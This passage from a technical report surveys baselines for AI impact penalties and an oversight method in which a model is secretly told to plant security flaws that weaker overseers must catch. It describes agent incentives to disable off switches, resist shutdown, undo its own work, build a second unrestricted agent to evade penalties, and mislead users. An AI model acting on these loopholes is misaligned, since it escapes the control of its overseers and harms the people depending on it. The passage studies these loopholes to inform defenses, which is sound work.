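Each step adds the new deviation, multiplied by the discount factor γ, and subtracts the old one. When the agent adds up the discounted steps, the intermediate deviations cancel and only the last one remains. For the tank, if γ is 1, each hour contributes 1 and the total is 10. The agent no longer gains by waiting, and idle hours add nothing. But if it pours the water back before the end, the total returns to zero, so the penalty still favors undoing the task.

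Armstrong and Levinstein offer a remedy for that too, although they devised it for a slightly different problem. They worried that if an AI visibly did anything, the news might spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI research. There might then be no value of μ at which the AI did useful work with a low impact. Their solution was to include the desired result in both of the worlds being compared.

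In their example, an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random selector recommends one instead. If the recommended stock later outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares two worlds in which the owners make this announcement, one with the AI and one without it. In the world without the AI, the random selector happened to recommend the winner. The owners are richer in both worlds, so the AI doesn't reduce its penalty by making them poor again. A designer could likewise compare the tank with a world in which the trough happened to be full.

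The desired result must be reasonably likely without the AI. Otherwise, the world where it happens by luck is so strange that resembling it offers little protection. The method also gives no protection where the designer makes an exemption. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an exempted message from the AI to its owners can still be very dangerous.

### Reversing old work

Undoing a change becomes more dangerous as people come to rely on it. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that has already done something with large effects, perhaps because its designer had not yet given it an impact penalty or because another incentive outweighed the penalty. An inaction baseline that runs from the agent's first day then gives it a reason to reverse as much of its past work as possible, regardless of the damage this causes.

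Suppose an agent diverted a stream two years before its designer added the penalty, and a family has since built a house on the dry bed. In the baseline world the stream still flows there, so the agent incurs a penalty every day the bed stays dry. Sending the water back would reduce the penalty. Even the destruction of the house could reduce it, because the family would never have built there without the diversion.

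The designer could start the baseline on the day the new penalty takes effect, which would remove the incentive to flood the house but would also excuse any damage the agent did before that day. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. An agent that opened a door on its way out would still have a reason to close it, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago. The length of the period is hard to choose, because the penalty doesn't count effects that appear after the period ends.

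### Paying to have fewer options

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Stuart Armstrong showed that an impact penalty can lead an agent to restrict its own abilities for no useful purpose. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its later choices. Such an agent can be exploited, losing reward to its environment and getting nothing of value in return. His "initial state" baseline is this report's starting-state baseline.

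In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button and would stay there if it did nothing, so the auxiliary goal's baseline value is γ⁷, or about 0.48 if γ is 0.9. The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one, where the value rises to γ³, or about 0.73. At that point the robot incurs a penalty of 0.25β for being able to reach the red button sooner, even though it was never going to press that button.

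Suppose the robot can temporarily disable its own ability to move south. If it does this in a way that always keeps the red button seven steps away, the value stays at 0.48 and the penalty falls to zero. The robot would give up a little reward to do this, even though it loses only moves it had no plan to make. It then takes the same route to the blue button as before. The starting-state baseline gives the same result, because an idle robot in this example never leaves its starting square.

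Two days later, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong traced the cause to the deviation measure. The agent's actions don't alter the baseline state under either of these baselines. If the deviation depends only on the actual state and the baseline state, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the agent gains nothing by restricting its own future actions. The water level is such a measure, since the tank holds 70 units whether or not the agent has disabled its own tap. Attainable utility is different because it depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it.

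Armstrong added that this distinction is partly a matter of description. A designer can describe a robot that has lost the action "south" as having entered a state in which "south" has the same effect as some other action. Under this description, the robot counts as time-consistent, but it still has a reason to enter that state.

One reader replied that the trick works only if the penalty calculation takes the restriction into account. An outside program could calculate the red button's value as though the robot still had all its moves. That would remove the incentive in this example, but it would also leave out real losses of ability, such as a broken wheel. Another reader thought the incentive could sometimes be useful, because it might lead an agent to gain power only in the narrow form its task needs.

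The argument is an objection to measures of what the agent can do, such as attainable utility. It doesn't help a designer choose among the standard baselines, because Armstrong found the same fault with the stepwise baseline.

### The legal meanings of "no action"

US environmental review has used a form of the inaction baseline, the no-action alternative, for decades, though agencies soon asked what "no action" meant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), NEPA covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year.

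The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, gave "no action" two meanings in a memorandum to agencies, *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981). For a proposed project, such as a new dam, "no action" means that the project does not go ahead. When an agency revises a plan for land it already manages, "no action" means continuing with the present plan. The Council thought that an alternative with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise" in the second situation.

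The choice between these meanings can reverse the result. Suppose loggers take 100 truckloads of timber a day out of a national forest, and a new plan would reduce this to 80. The new plan removes 20 fewer truckloads a day than the present plan, but 80 more than if the forest were unmanaged and nobody logged it. The Council's reading suits an agency choosing between realistic plans, but under it the remaining 80 truckloads don't count as an effect of the decision.

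The designer of an AI agent has to make the same choice when defining the null action. If an agent already controls a building's heating in winter, doing nothing could mean turning the heating off or leaving last week's schedule in place. If it means turning the heating off, the pipes freeze in the baseline world, and the agent is penalized for keeping them intact. If it means leaving the schedule in place, the agent can continue to waste fuel without penalty. The Future of Life Institute (2018), in an article on relative reachability, cautioned that null actions are not always available or meaningful. The Council's answer for land management shows that people can still agree on a default in such cases, but they do so by looking at what the agency was already doing, because the phrase "no action" does not specify the default.

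The memorandum also asks agencies to include what other people would predictably do. If refusing permission for a railroad would lead someone to build a road instead, the no-action alternative has to include the road and its trucks. The same issue arises for AI in Armstrong and Levinstein's example, where the designers would try the switch again.

People also react to what an agent does, and the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for those reactions because they would not have occurred if it had never acted. This gives the agent a reason to influence how people respond. But if human reactions were simply exempted, an agent could avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the effects for it, according to the reply to *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*.

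The Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn the memorandum. It also rescinded the regulations that the memorandum explained, and made the rescission final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The no-action alternative remains in law because Congress wrote it into the act in 2023.

Agencies' experience with the no-action alternative provides little evidence about repeated penalties or undoing a task. The act doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option, and the agency isn't penalized again each year that a finished dam differs from the river that would have been there. It therefore has no reason to build the dam, collect the benefit and then demolish it. An agent penalized at every step does have a reason to undo its work this way, but no one could have learned that from 45 years of impact statements.

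The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires a developer to describe the current state of the environment (the "baseline scenario"). The developer must also outline how the environment would probably evolve without the project. For the tank, the developer would report both the 100 units there now and the 80 that would remain after ten hours. The forecast has to cover natural changes only as far as the developer can assess them with reasonable effort from the available information and scientific knowledge. A developer with poor data can say so and give a rough outline, but an agent's penalty formula needs a number for the baseline at every step, however weak the evidence.

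## Comparing with doing nothing at the present step

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and takes everything the agent did earlier as given. After nine hours the water tank holds 73 units. If the agent drew nothing in the tenth hour, the leak alone would lower the level to 71, which is the baseline for that hour. The actual level is 70, so the deviation is 1. The other nine hours give the same result, so the total over ten hours is 10, one for each unit the agent drew. With the inaction baseline the total was 55, and it kept growing after the agent had stopped.

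### Why count each effect only once

The main advantage of this baseline is that the agent has no later penalty to reduce by undoing its work. Suppose the agent has filled the horses' trough and pours the ten units back into the tank during the eleventh hour. The tank then holds 78 units instead of the 68 it would have held if the agent had done nothing that hour, so a measure that counts differences in both directions adds another 10β to the penalty.

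Tampering with the leak gains the agent little either. If the agent halves the leak at the start, the penalty for the first hour falls to zero. But from the second hour on, the slower leak is part of the baseline, and each unit the agent draws adds β to the penalty again. Halving the leak therefore reduces the total penalty by only β, compared with 55β under the inaction baseline.

For the same reason, the penalty gives the agent no incentive to undo its earlier work. For the agent that diverted a stream, today's baseline includes both the dry bed and the family's house on it. The agent can also avoid further penalties by stopping, whatever it has done before. With the inaction baseline, it could do this only before its first action.

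The stepwise baseline is also easier to predict. A designer who uses the inaction baseline for an agent that has run for a year has to simulate a year without it. In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline needs only the present state and a forecast of the next step. California's Supreme Court worried about small errors in a growth rate building up over twenty years, and forecasting only an hour ahead largely avoids that problem. However, damage the agent has already done becomes part of the stepwise baseline, and limiting the side effects of each step doesn't limit their total over many steps.

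### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency* as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. They assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, the designers can redirect it, but if it has broken an expensive machine on the way, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore remain able to do the right task well, even though nobody has specified that task yet. They try to preserve this ability by preserving the robot's ability to do many other tasks, because damage tends to affect many tasks at once. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every task that needs a clean floor.

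The designer supplies the task reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal g, the agent learns a value Q_g(s, a), the most reward it could collect for g if it took action a in state s and then did its best for g. The agent then compares each possible action with the null action, written ∅, in the same state:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_g |Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, ∅)|

The units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary, so the method divides this sum by what the agent could collect in total after doing nothing:

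Scale(s) = Σ_g Q_g(s, ∅)

The agent's reward is then R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where λ has the same role as β. For example, suppose that after doing nothing the agent could collect 6 for one goal and 4 for another, and breaking a machine would reduce the 6 to 3. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so with λ at 0.67 the agent's reward falls by about 0.2.

Turner and his co-authors penalize gains in ability partly because people may want to switch the agent off. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown can achieve more than one that has been switched off, so a rule that penalizes only losses would not penalize hiding.

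Turner et al. also link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that people had already arranged the world to suit them when the agent arrived. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will arrange it. For the stepwise baseline, it is that people keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, so the comparison should include their adjustments.

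### Five small tests

The team tested the method on five small boards. On the first four, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. On the fifth, it earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and failed if it put the vase back. The agent had 30 random auxiliary goals, although the team found that five were enough.

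The full method used the stepwise baseline, counted gains as well as losses, and looked ahead up to nine steps with a perfect model. Each of the other versions changed part of this method.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
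| Only losses penalized | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No model for looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The vase and pallet results agree with the gridworld experiment by Krakovna's team, but the off-switch results do not. In Krakovna's experiment, every agent with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, while in Turner's the agent disabled it, so the result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

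The version without a model failed the off-switch test because Q values assume that the agent will pursue the goal from the next step onwards. For example, suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a Q value of 250. Doing nothing now has a Q value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although the choice is between staying on and shutting down. The full method avoided this by assuming that the agent would also do nothing afterwards, in which case the switch would turn it off.

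### Larger boards

In 2019, it was unclear whether these methods would work outside tiny environments. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. They wrote that attainable utility preservation would need more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

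Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained an agent with a stepwise penalty in SafeLife, where boards have billions of possible states, compared with dozens for the earlier boards. The agent earned rewards for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward ignored the green cells scattered over the board, so destroying them was a side effect. Although the training penalty was stepwise, the researchers scored this side effect against an inaction baseline, comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the board had developed on its own.

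Learning values for dozens of random goals would have taken too long, so the team used one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations. It then spent the last 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The team generally used four sets of eight random boards for each task and averaged the results over five seeds per set.

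The results varied with the task. These figures compare the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

- In the easiest building task, it caused 27.8% of the side effects and earned more reward.
- In the task of removing red cells, it caused about three quarters of the side effects for a similar reward.
- In a building task with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less.
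- In a building task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward.

Another agent used the starting state as its baseline and was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value. On the three boards where nothing changed by itself, it was competitive with the agent that had the attainable utility penalty, earning less reward on all three but doing less damage on two. Where yellow cells kept appearing, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

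The experiment shows that the whole method can work on large boards, but it doesn't show that the stepwise baseline was responsible, because no agent combined the attainable utility penalty with another baseline. The main tests also used the boards the agents had trained on. In a separate test with a new board for every episode, some settings still reduced side effects without lowering reward. However, the method was sensitive to λ. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

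### Damage that comes later

Comparing only the next state with the baseline misses delayed effects, because by the time a vase falls off the conveyor belt where the agent put it, it falls in the baseline too. Inaction rollouts fill this gap by comparing two simulated futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The version by Krakovna and colleagues gives each future a single value:

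RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k idle steps from state s, V is the value of that state for some goal, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The future in which the agent left the vase on its shelf is worth 1, and the future with the vase on the belt is worth 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or about 0.98 if γ is 0.99, and the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is β times that difference. If the agent then does nothing, the two simulated futures are identical from the next step on, so the agent incurs no second penalty when the vase breaks.

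Damage that takes longer to happen counts for less. On a belt that took 100 steps to carry the vase to the end, the difference would be 0.37. A comparison at a single moment nine steps ahead, by contrast, would give 1 for the short belt and 0 for the long one.

US environmental review resembles this version of the stepwise baseline when one agency carries out many projects. For each new dam, the agency forecasts one future with the dam and one without, and both forecasts start from the rivers as earlier dams have changed them. Demolishing an old dam therefore doesn't help the agency in the review of a new one, just as undoing past work doesn't help the agent. The resemblance is weaker in timing, because an agency reviews a few large decisions, while an agent may take thousands of small actions, most of which make little sense if the agent then stops.

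Lindner and colleagues illustrate that difficulty with an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it takes off and then does nothing, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty reflects a crash the agent never intended. They suggest simulating what the agent will actually do next, for example by letting it follow its current policy. A comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a similar problem on a winding road, where the agent can incur a new penalty each time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash.

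The post itself describes a more deliberate kind of delayed effect. An agent builds a second agent with the same goal and from then on takes only the null action. Its behavior then matches the stepwise baseline, so it incurs no penalty while the second agent works without restriction. The commenter replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, and that with rollouts the agent would be penalized for whatever the second agent went on to do. This works only if the auxiliary goals are sensitive to changes made by someone other than the agent. A further reply was that the penalty might still be worth accepting, since the agent incurs it once and the second agent could control its own effects very precisely. Rollouts therefore weaken the trick but do not ensure that building a second agent incurs a larger penalty than doing the job directly.

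### The open door

Even a perfect rollout gives the agent no reason to prevent damage that it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to open the door of a house to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by shutting the door behind it.

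When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards, so the wind breaks the vase in the rollout and the agent incurs the penalty. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later shuts the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and let the wind break the vase, so the baseline now includes a broken vase and walking away adds no penalty.

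As an invented example, suppose a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, β is 10 and the agent loses 1 point for each extra step. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses 5 points for opening the door. It then loses nothing more for leaving the door open, but 1 more point for the extra step of shutting it. If the measure also penalizes gains, it loses another 5 for saving the vase. The agent therefore goes to the store and lets the vase break.

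In the inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays whole. If the agent lets the vase break and walks for six more steps, it receives a penalty of 5 at each step, or 30 in all. Shutting the door reduces its reward by 1, so the agent does that instead.

Simulating the agent's real plans, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would only partly solve this. An agent that planned to shut the door would incur no penalty for the vase when it opened the door. Once outside, it could abandon that plan and leave the door open without penalty, because the vase would break in the new baseline too. Someone would have to hold the agent to its plan, much as a 2026 court ruling required promised mitigation to be binding.

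### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Shutting the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Krakovna et al. (2020) argue that the difference lies in the purpose of the task. The purpose of the rescue is to keep the vase whole, so the agent should not undo it. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, and breaking a vase at home is not part of the errand, so the agent should shut the door to prevent the breakage.

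The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive for both kinds of offsetting, cleaning up delayed damage and undoing the task, and the stepwise baseline removes both incentives. A designer who wants the agent to clean up delayed damage must therefore accept some incentive to undo the task, unless something outside the baseline removes it.

Krakovna and colleagues propose returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to deter the agent from undoing the task's result. In the rescue, the agent would earn a reward at every step while the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. If it earns 10 points a step and the penalty for departing from the baseline is 5, putting the vase back would lose more in reward than it would save in penalties. They consider this a reasonable demand on the designer, because someone who sets a task should be able to describe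 what it is meant to achieve, even though nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing its task may also lead it to accept harmful effects that come with the finished task. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns its reward gradually as it works. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. This last objection is especially awkward because Turner's team had chosen its measure partly to make agents easier to switch off.

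The designer could also restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the new baseline would begin with the vase safe, so the agent would receive no penalty for leaving it that way. Opening the door earns no reward, so the old baseline, with the vase whole, would still apply on the way to the store. This works only if rewards are rare and each marks a completed piece of the task. If the agent received a small reward for every step toward the store, the baseline would restart before the agent had shut the door. The designer would also need rollouts at each restart, or the agent could escape a penalty for damage that hasn't happened yet.

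Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to reverse anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. Reaching the store doesn't cause the vase at home to break, so the agent could shut the door. They suggest this only for tasks with a clear goal state, and someone has to supply the graph.

Comparing the next state with the present one, in which the vase is still whole, would penalize an agent for letting the wind break the vase, even if the alternative was to do nothing. But the agent would incur a much larger penalty for letting people switch it off, because at present it is on and able to pursue its goals. It would also have a reason to stop other people's changes, as with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is good,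 so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. After the agent has opened the door, however, the default is partly the result of its own action, but the stepwise baseline still treats it as something the agent didn't cause.

### A default action for language models

Overman and Bayati adapted the stepwise comparison for language-model agents in 2026, in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. A main model proposes several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. Weaker models, the overseers, also score every action, and the penalty adds up how far their scores depart from those they give to a default action a₀ in the same situation:

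Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The formula is Turner's penalty with the overseers' scores qᵢ in place of learned Q values. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ. The main addition is a rule that adjusts λ after every decision:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss (1 if the action was harmful, 0 if not), α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches α or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires the default action to be harmless and the overseers' scores to distinguish every other action from it. If λ rises far enough, the agent always takes the default.

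Their first test used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. In half the cases on average, it received a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The default, or "null action", was the patch written with the least effort.

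| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of planted flaws close to the target but sacrificed much of the patches' usefulness. With a target of 5%, it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the most thorough patch from the default. It adapted well when conditions changed. In a run where the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80%, the flaw rate during the bad period was 6.1% for a target of 5%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. The rate also stayed near its targets when the experiment was repeated with models from the GPT-5.4 family.

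Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the default, including picking the patch with the highest average score from the overseers. With a target of 10%, the rates of planted flaws ranged from 9.8% to 11.1%. The rule for λ pushes the rate toward the target whatever the default is, so these similar rates don't show that the choice of baseline is unimportant. A poor default could still make the agent less useful, and the comparison doesn't include figures for problems solved.

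The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond those of the default, so the default was harmless by definition. In one game, the unrestricted agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the figures were 10.9% and 49.0, while always taking the default gave 0% and 35.0.

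For most real tasks, somebody would have to find a harmless default and report harm soon after it happened. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates some noise and delay in those reports, but they consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average rate. The method also has no inaction rollouts, so the penalty reflects delayed harm only if the overseers can foresee it. For example, a hidden security flaw causes no harm until an attacker finds it, and the overseers would have to foresee that harm from the patch and a few files.

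## Replacing inaction with safe conduct, authorized conduct or future tasks

The inaction and stepwise baselines work best when doing nothing is harmless, but doing nothing often causes harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where the null action at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills a passenger's coffee, the stepwise baseline compares the result with a crash that would also have spilled the coffee, so the agent incurs no penalty for the spill.

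Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrecked car counts as a deviation of 0.9 and spilled coffee as 0.01. If the measure penalizes only losses, careful and careless driving both score 0, because neither loses anything that survives in the baseline. If it also penalizes gains, careful driving scores 0.91 and careless driving 0.90. The agent then gets a slightly lower penalty by spilling the coffee, and would get a much lower one by crashing.

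Going back to the inaction baseline helps if the car was parked when the agent took over, because an idle agent would have left it in the garage with the coffee upright. But the passenger's arrival at work also counts as a deviation, so the agent has a reason to drive them home again. If the car was moving when the agent took over, the inaction baseline includes a crash as well.

Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in environments that are very sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving. Almost any action soon makes the world very different from how it would be if the agent had done nothing. With a heavy penalty the agent never acts, and with a light one it may cause real damage. Better prediction makes the problem worse because the agent foresees more of the differences. In 2021 they called designing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem that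 researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

### A safe policy written by experts

Lindner and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that experts design a policy they know to be safe. The penalty formula stays the same, but the baseline becomes the state that would result if the agent followed this policy instead of taking the null action. If the policy is to follow the road at a steady speed, the car in the baseline stays on the road with the coffee upright. Careful driving then scores close to 0, and spilling the coffee scores 0.01.

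This works best for a machine with one job and a well-understood fallback. For example, an elevator can stop at the nearest floor and open its doors. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy can take a long time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested following the road as a better default for the car, but noted that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

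The agent also incurs no penalty for damage that the safe policy would have done. If the experts choose "brake hard and pull over", that policy would spill the coffee, so the agent can spill it without penalty. The safe policy therefore has to protect the coffee as well as the passengers.

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should be safe. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a policy that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings, while Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent whatever happens by default, good or bad. Suppose a delivery robot passes a kitchen where somebody has left a tap running. If the baseline is the null action, the kitchen floods in both the actual and baseline worlds, so the robot incurs no penalty. If the baseline is the experts' policy and that policy includes turning off taps, the robot is penalized for the flood. People might want a robot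 to turn off taps, but the penalty then enforces a duty to help and gives the robot a reason to intervene in other people's affairs whenever the experts' policy would. The experts can limit this by writing a policy only for what the agent already controls, such as the car's steering.

### What people expected the agent to do

Any driver on a busy highway could cause a pile-up by falling asleep. If the baseline is the null action, each driver has an enormous effect on everyone nearby just by staying awake. People don't think of ordinary driving this way because they expect drivers to stay awake. If the baseline is instead what people expect, ordinary driving has almost no impact, and falling asleep at the wheel has a large one.

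This baseline is most useful where people have made plans that depend on the agent. Suppose a robot brings a patient's medicine at nine every morning and one day stays in its charging dock. The robot has taken the null action, so the stepwise baseline shows no deviation, but the patient has no medicine. A baseline built from the patient's expectations would count the missed delivery as a deviation.

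However, expectations are hard to quantify. An expectation is a forecast of a world that may not happen, so the designer still needs a counterfactual and must also find out what people expected. Two people may expect different things from the same agent, and in an unusual situation they may expect nothing definite. Under this baseline, an agent also incurs no penalty for harm that people have come to expect, such as cups broken by an office robot that everyone knows is clumsy. Expectations are therefore better for explaining what people find surprising or significant than for identifying which damage an agent should avoid.

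### Handing the decision to a person

An agent that does not know which actions are safe can let someone else choose. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a method by its research associate Vanessa Kosoy in which a learning algorithm occasionally lets an external advisor choose an action. Kosoy used this method to derive a regret bound, a guaranteed limit on how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. Most known regret bounds assume either that the world resets after each episode or that it contains no traps, meaning mistakes from which the learner can't recover. Kosoy's bound needs neither assumption.

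The same arrangement provides a baseline, the world in which the agent hands every decision to its user. A designer can require the agent to do no worse than that, as judged by the user's own beliefs. In simplified form:

E[V if the user decides everything] − E[V if the agent acts] ≤ ε

V is the value of the outcome to the user, E is the average over what the user thinks might happen, and ε is a small allowance. The agent can always meet the requirement by delegating. On the winding road, the comparison car has a human driver. This baseline also shows that the clinic's answering agent did worse than the receptionist it replaced.

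This baseline is safe only if the person can safely take control. A sleeping passenger can't take the wheel in half a second, so handing over the car would be as dangerous as the null action. The agent also has to predict what the user would do, and it might raise the user's estimate of success by misleading them rather than by doing the job well.

One way to limit the last risk is to keep the agent close to what the user might plausibly have done. In quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the set is what the user might do, the user would do something disastrous once in 1,000 times, and the agent picks from the top 5%. Even if every disastrous action is in that 5%, the chance of disaster is at most 0.001 / 0.05, or 2%. The bound is useful for a single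 choice but less so for thousands. Krakovna and colleagues object that quantilization doesn't consistently remove the incentive for side effects, since the agent will still sometimes sample harmful actions.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Nayebi combines them in strict order of priority, so no amount of task reward can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that an agent built this way accepts correction in a simple off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

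Nayebi's approach includes deference but still needs an impact baseline, because it measures low impact with an extension of attainable utility preservation. Ranking low impact strictly above the task may make the baseline more important, because avoiding even a small deviation then takes priority over finishing the task. The designer therefore has to be careful about what counts as no deviation.

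### Harm measured from a norm

Philosophers and computer scientists who define harm need a comparison too. The usual counterfactual account holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), point out that "without it" need not mean doing nothing. In their definition, nobody can answer the question of whether an action was harmful until they have specified a default action or policy, along with a causal model of the situation and a utility function. In the simplest case, where every outcome is certain, the harm is:

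max(U(default) − U(actual), 0)

Here U is how well off the person is. As an invented example, an agent at a clinic chooses between two drugs for a patient. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patient's health will be 40 without treatment, 60 with the older drug and 90 with the newer one. The default determines whether the agent has done any harm:

| Default | Harm from giving the older drug | Harm from doing nothing |
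|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Older drug | 0 | 20 |
| Newer drug | 30 | 50 |

If the default is no treatment, an agent that ignores every patient counts as harmless. A doctor would probably take the accepted treatment for the disease as the default, and if that is the newer drug, giving the older one counts as harmful. Many professions have norms of this kind, which are attractive to a designer because they have usually been debated at length. In the winding road example, the designer could likewise replace the null action with whatever a careful driver would do.

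Richens and his co-authors offer no general method for choosing the default, but they argue that avoiding the choice, either by using one universal default such as inaction or by considering every alternative action, gives counterintuitive answers in some cases. If every alternative were considered, an agent that gave the older drug at the clinic would always count as harmful if somebody could have given a better one, even if the clinic had never stocked it.

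Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone only if it caused their outcome and that outcome is worse than the default. The second condition separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. In one of their cases, somebody could have made Robin better off but did not. Robin was not harmed if the default is his situation without the benefit, but he was harmed if the default is higher, perhaps because he had good reason to count on the benefit. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, as happens with euthanasia, and therefore about whether there was harm.

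Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance detrimental if it leaves the world worse than it would have been without the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase meets that definition without causing a catastrophe, so they add a much lower reference point called orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The degree of catastrophe depends on where the outcome falls between the two. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and an unrelated one is worth 0, an agent that leaves people with 10 has destroyed 90% of that value. This measure can be used to analyze risk, but an agent couldn't compute it as a penalty because it depends on preferences that nobody has fully written down.

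### What the agent was authorized to do

The designer can compare the agent's changes with what the user authorized, which requires neither a null action nor a simulation of a world without the agent. A user who asks an agent to delete old drafts has authorized it to delete those drafts but not contracts. In the winding road example, the passenger authorized a ride to work but not spilled coffee. The office tests described in the first section used this method.

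Companies' published rules for language models are closer to this view than to an impact penalty. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec distinguishes misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and ask when necessary. To limit damage from execution mistakes, the Spec recommends "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds", among other measures.

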